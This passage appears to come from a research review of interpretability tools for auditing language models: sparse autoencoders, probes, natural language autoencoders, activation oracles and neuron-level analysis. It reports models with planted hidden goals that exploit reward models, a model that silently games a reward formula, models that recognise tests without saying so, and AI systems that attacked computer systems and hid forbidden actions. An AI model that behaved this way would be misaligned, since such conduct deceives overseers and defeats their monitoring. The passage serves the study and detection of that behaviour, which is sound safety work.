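
Peng and colleagues explain the difference partly by noting that an SAE's reconstruction can't contain more about a concept than the activation it came from, so a classifier that reads the activation directly has at least as much information. For discovery, the SAE supplies a list of candidates short enough to search. Mistakes also matter less in discovery than in detection. A latent that misses half the headlines about protests is a poor detector, but it can still lead researchers to suspect that such headlines get more clicks, and they can then label the headlines for protest and check.

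There are exceptions on both sides of this division. Peng and colleagues acknowledge that SAEs have had some recent successes with known concepts, especially where cost matters. SAEs may face the weakest competition in discovery, but they have also done badly at it. In *AuditBench*, they gave little help to an auditing agent that did not know which behaviour researchers had planted in each model.

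### A named target without examples

The methods that beat SAEs needed more than the name of a concept such as deception. A probe needs labelled examples, and a language model that reads transcripts needs text in which the concept is visible. Synthetic examples are easy to make for the Golden Gate Bridge, because any text that mentions the bridge will do. But a model told to write a deceptive answer is following an instruction, which may differ internally from deceiving someone on its own initiative. Genuine examples of models deceiving on their own initiative are scarce.

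Errors are tolerable in discovery because annotators can check the results, and that check is also missing here. Annotators can decide whether a headline mentions a protest, but they can't tell from a transcript whether a model is lying when it denies having a hidden goal.

A shortage of examples makes it harder to train a probe, but it doesn't give SAEs the advantage. Kantamneni and colleagues found no average benefit from SAE probes even with as few as two training examples. Scarcity can also affect an SAE during its own training, because a concept that is rare in the training text may get no latent at all.

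A better argument for keeping a dictionary is that it may expose flaws in the labeled examples used to train a probe. A probe learns whatever separates the two sets of examples. If the honest examples are also the cautious ones, the probe may learn to detect caution, and it will score well on any test set with the same flaw. Peng and colleagues point to medicine, where accurate models have repeatedly relied on features that should have been irrelevant. They suggest using SAEs to find such features in text.

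With a dictionary, researchers can list the latents that distinguish their examples and look for ones that don't belong. Google DeepMind's latent for question marks is a small example. A dense probe trained on the same prompts could have used question marks too, but nobody would have noticed by looking at its thousands of weights.

A dictionary can only reveal flaws that it has latents for. The probe is also still useful, since researchers who find a flaw can correct the data and retrain the probe. DeepMind did this, and the dense probe remained the better detector.

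### Adding labels to a dictionary

Someone who wants both a dictionary and a particular target could build the target into the dictionary. Concept bottleneck models, which Koh and colleagues introduced in 2020, do something similar for ordinary classifiers. The network must predict from a layer of units that stand for concepts chosen beforehand, originally by experts and in some later work by a language model. A doctor could see which concepts led to a diagnosis.

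An SAE can be adapted in the same spirit by reserving one latent for the target and adding a third term to the loss:

$$L = \lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1 + \mu\,\ell(z_1, y)$$

Here *y* is the label, *z*₁ is the reserved latent, and ℓ is large when the two disagree. The last term drops out on text without labels. The number μ sets how much the label matters compared with reconstruction.

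The extra term addresses two problems with ordinary SAEs. A rare target can get a latent even if this barely reduces the reconstruction error, because the researcher can make μ as large as they like. The term also discourages feature absorption, at least on labelled examples. If a latent for false alibis fired instead of the reserved deception latent, the term would increase the loss.

But the reserved latent depends on the labels as much as a probe does. If the labels track caution instead of honesty, the latent will too. With few labelled examples, the latent may also match them by chance. The main advantage over a probe is the rest of the dictionary, which shows what else is active when the reserved latent fires.

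### Explanations in words

A dictionary of any kind can describe an activation only in terms of its own latents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, replace the list of latents with ordinary text. A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two language models, both made from copies of the model under study. The verbaliser receives an activation in place of one token of its prompt and writes a description of up to about 500 tokens. The reconstructor reads only the description and tries to produce the original activation. Training minimises the same kind of error as in an SAE:

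$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - R(t)\rVert_2^2, \qquad t \sim V(x)$$

where *t* is the text that the verbaliser *V* writes for activation *x*, and *R* is the reconstructor.

Untrained copies wrote nonsense because the verbaliser had never received an activation as input. The researchers therefore first trained it to produce Claude Opus 4.5's summaries of the preceding text, which gave an explained variance of 0.3 to 0.4. They then used reinforcement learning to reward descriptions from which the reconstructor could rebuild the activation, which raised the explained variance to between 0.6 and 0.8.

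Anthropic used NLAs in its audit of Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The explanations mentioned that language well before the model wrote in it, and described the user as a non-native English speaker. This led the researchers to faulty training data that paired prompts translated into English with answers left in the original language. Researchers probably wouldn't have thought to train a probe that could find this.

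Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also repeated the auditing game in which a model secretly tries to exploit the errors of reward models. In earlier work, an auditing agent succeeded with an SAE only if the SAE had been trained on text that included the synthetic documents used to teach the model about those errors. In the repeat, both the SAE and the NLA were trained only on general text. Agents that could chat with the model and use the NLA identified the hidden goal without searching the training data. SAEs did not reliably help in any version of the test. Their latents revealed individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but not the reason for them.

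The comparison is not quite even because the NLA began as a copy of the audited model, so its weights already contained some knowledge of the documents. A developer could do the same in practice, so the result is still useful, but it doesn't isolate the benefit of using words instead of latents. The choice of layer also mattered. An NLA two thirds of the way through the model mentioned individual habits but never reward models. When the agent could search just the early training data, it found the documents almost immediately, and the NLA added nothing.

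### Looking for one chosen thing with an NLA

The researchers did choose recognition of tests as a target in advance. For each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses, they took 50 random tokens, generated an explanation for each, and had a language model judge whether the explanation referred to a test. They counted a response as showing recognition if any of its 50 explanations did.

With so many chances for error, a false alarm on one token in 1,000 would flag about 5 percent of responses, so the researchers ran a control on 50 transcripts of people at Anthropic using Claude for programming. The method flagged two, both about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5 percent of responses on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those 10 the model never mentioned a test in its own words. Rewriting the prompts to be more realistic lowered the rate or left it unchanged.

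The method also missed cases. In a blackmail scenario, the model wrote that it might be in a test more often than the explanations mentioned one. These remarks were a small part of long responses, so a random sample could easily skip them, but even the explanations for neighbouring tokens did not mention a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues recommend using the rates only to compare one set of responses with another. They did not compare NLAs with linear probes on this task, and they accept that probes might also work.

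Activation oracles, another tool in *AuditBench*, are more direct than sparse autoencoders when the target is chosen in advance. They learn from labelled examples to answer questions about activations, so a researcher can ask whether the model represents its current input as a test.

The question can suggest an answer, though. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained oracles, rewording a question changed the scores by around 10 percent. Asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks, one oracle gave an unfounded explanation about memorable brand names. For this reason, they treat an NLA's unprompted mention of a test as stronger evidence than an oracle's "yes" when asked about one. Huang and colleagues tried to tie an oracle's answers more closely to the activation by first passing the activation through a sparse layer of learned concepts, which brings back something like a dictionary.

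### Why the explanations can be false

NLAs also produce false claims about the input text. Given a passage about Korean historical records, one named a chronicle that the passage did not mention. Training rewards reconstruction, and an invented detail on the right subject can still help the reconstructor produce an activation close to the original. The rate of false claims was substantial and stayed about the same throughout training.

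Claims about the general theme of a text were right more often than names or quotations, and claims that recurred over several tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim usually damaged the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the differences were too noisy to check individual claims.

The two models could also learn to encode information in the text that people can't see. The researchers tested for this by paraphrasing the explanations, shuffling their parts and translating them into French. Reconstruction became only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

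The accuracy figures all concern statements about the input, which anyone can check against the text. A safety team wants to rely on statements like "the model suspects a test", which can't be checked that way. The best available evidence for these comes from changing the model's activations. In one experiment, the user asked for an odd number, while a formula in the instructions rewarded even ones. Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the explanation, converted both versions into activations, and added the difference to the model's activation at a single token. This made odd answers more common than adding a random direction did. At least in this case, the model was evidently using something close to what the explanation described. A similar edit, meant to change the rhyme in the poem about the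 rabbit, worked only about half the time.

### Neurons with one main job

SAEs and NLAs both rest on the assumption that a model's own units are too tangled to read. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, October 2026) disputes this. Cammarata, a researcher at the interpretability company Goodfire, had helped establish the older view through work on a neuron in an image model that responded to both cats' faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation was superposition, but Cammarata says the neuron responds to a V-shaped contour that both share.

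The essay makes a similar claim about language models. A neuron's activation can be positive or negative, and Cammarata treats each sign as a separate "pole". In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90 percent of poles had one main job, about 7 percent had two related jobs, and between 2 and 4 percent remained unexplained. If neurons are this easy to read, researchers could study them directly instead of training a dictionary to approximate them.

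The 90 percent figure depends on what counts as one job. One neuron in the essay first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself". Cammarata calls this recursive generalisation and sees it as a single job with offshoots. According to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that the definition is too loose, that several of the examples still combine unrelated things, and that the work does not significantly change the outlook for interpretability. A 2023 project that Cammarata started at OpenAI found only about 1.7 percent of neurons interpretable, but thezvi warns in *I Can See Everything* that the two percentages are not comparable. Cammarata also advises against relying on a single score, because it changes depending on how weak activations are treated.

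In Goodfire's technical follow-up, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue that neurons are sparse as well as describable. In one model, keeping only the 320 most active of 4,096 neurons in each layer raised the prediction loss by 2.9 percent. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) applied the same limit on added loss to 23 open models. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons, and in the Gemma 3 family the share fell from 37.9 to 21.5 percent. But larger models have so many more neurons that the largest Gemma 3 model needed about 20 times as many per token as the smallest, which leaves more neurons to read, even though each one may be readable.

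The more serious difficulty for someone with a target in mind is that a neuron with a single function may not be the one they want. Huben's Othello dictionary had readable latents but lacked latents for most of the squares. Cammarata expects a similar problem with deception, which probably consists of many finer parts, and suggests mapping the whole network before examining the region of interest. That plan resembles enumerative safety and requires similar completeness. Qwen3-32B has more than 1.6 million of these neurons, each with two poles, so failing to explain even 2 percent of the poles would leave over 60,000 unexplained.

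Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested neurons on targets named in advance. They chose neurons using the passages that activated them, automatic descriptions and each neuron's contribution to the output. This required no labels or extra training, so someone who can name a danger but has no examples of it could do the same. The neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Steering models with the neurons worked about as well as trained methods, and the neurons also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours. Harmful text is much easier to recognise from its wording than a lie is, so the detection results may not extend to deception.

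### What the laboratories now work on

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had already given SAEs a lower priority after its experiments on harmful intent. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), Nanda, Smith and others wrote that the team had also stopped aiming to reverse-engineer whole models. It now starts from problems that matter for the safety of advanced AI and where its skills give it an advantage, and it measures progress with tests on current models. In a talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda gave Anthropic's study of test recognition in Claude Sonnet 4.5 as an influential example. In that study, simple directions worked about as well as SAE latents.

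Anthropic continued to develop SAEs during 2026, and the June issue of its *Circuits Updates* included a new variant, the turn-averaged SAE. But its interpretability team has moved away from the goal of a complete explanation. In December, Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours work likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

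Lindsey gives practical reasons. Newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down, so reading their outputs may catch fewer problems. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without written reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. AI systems have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions. When this happens, investigators want to know what the model was "thinking", often without knowing beforehand which concept to look for.

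Lindsey considers it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that read a model's activations directly, because its outputs may reveal less. NLAs also read activations, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues plan to use them in pre-release audits to check whether a model detects that it is being tested without mentioning this in its outputs.
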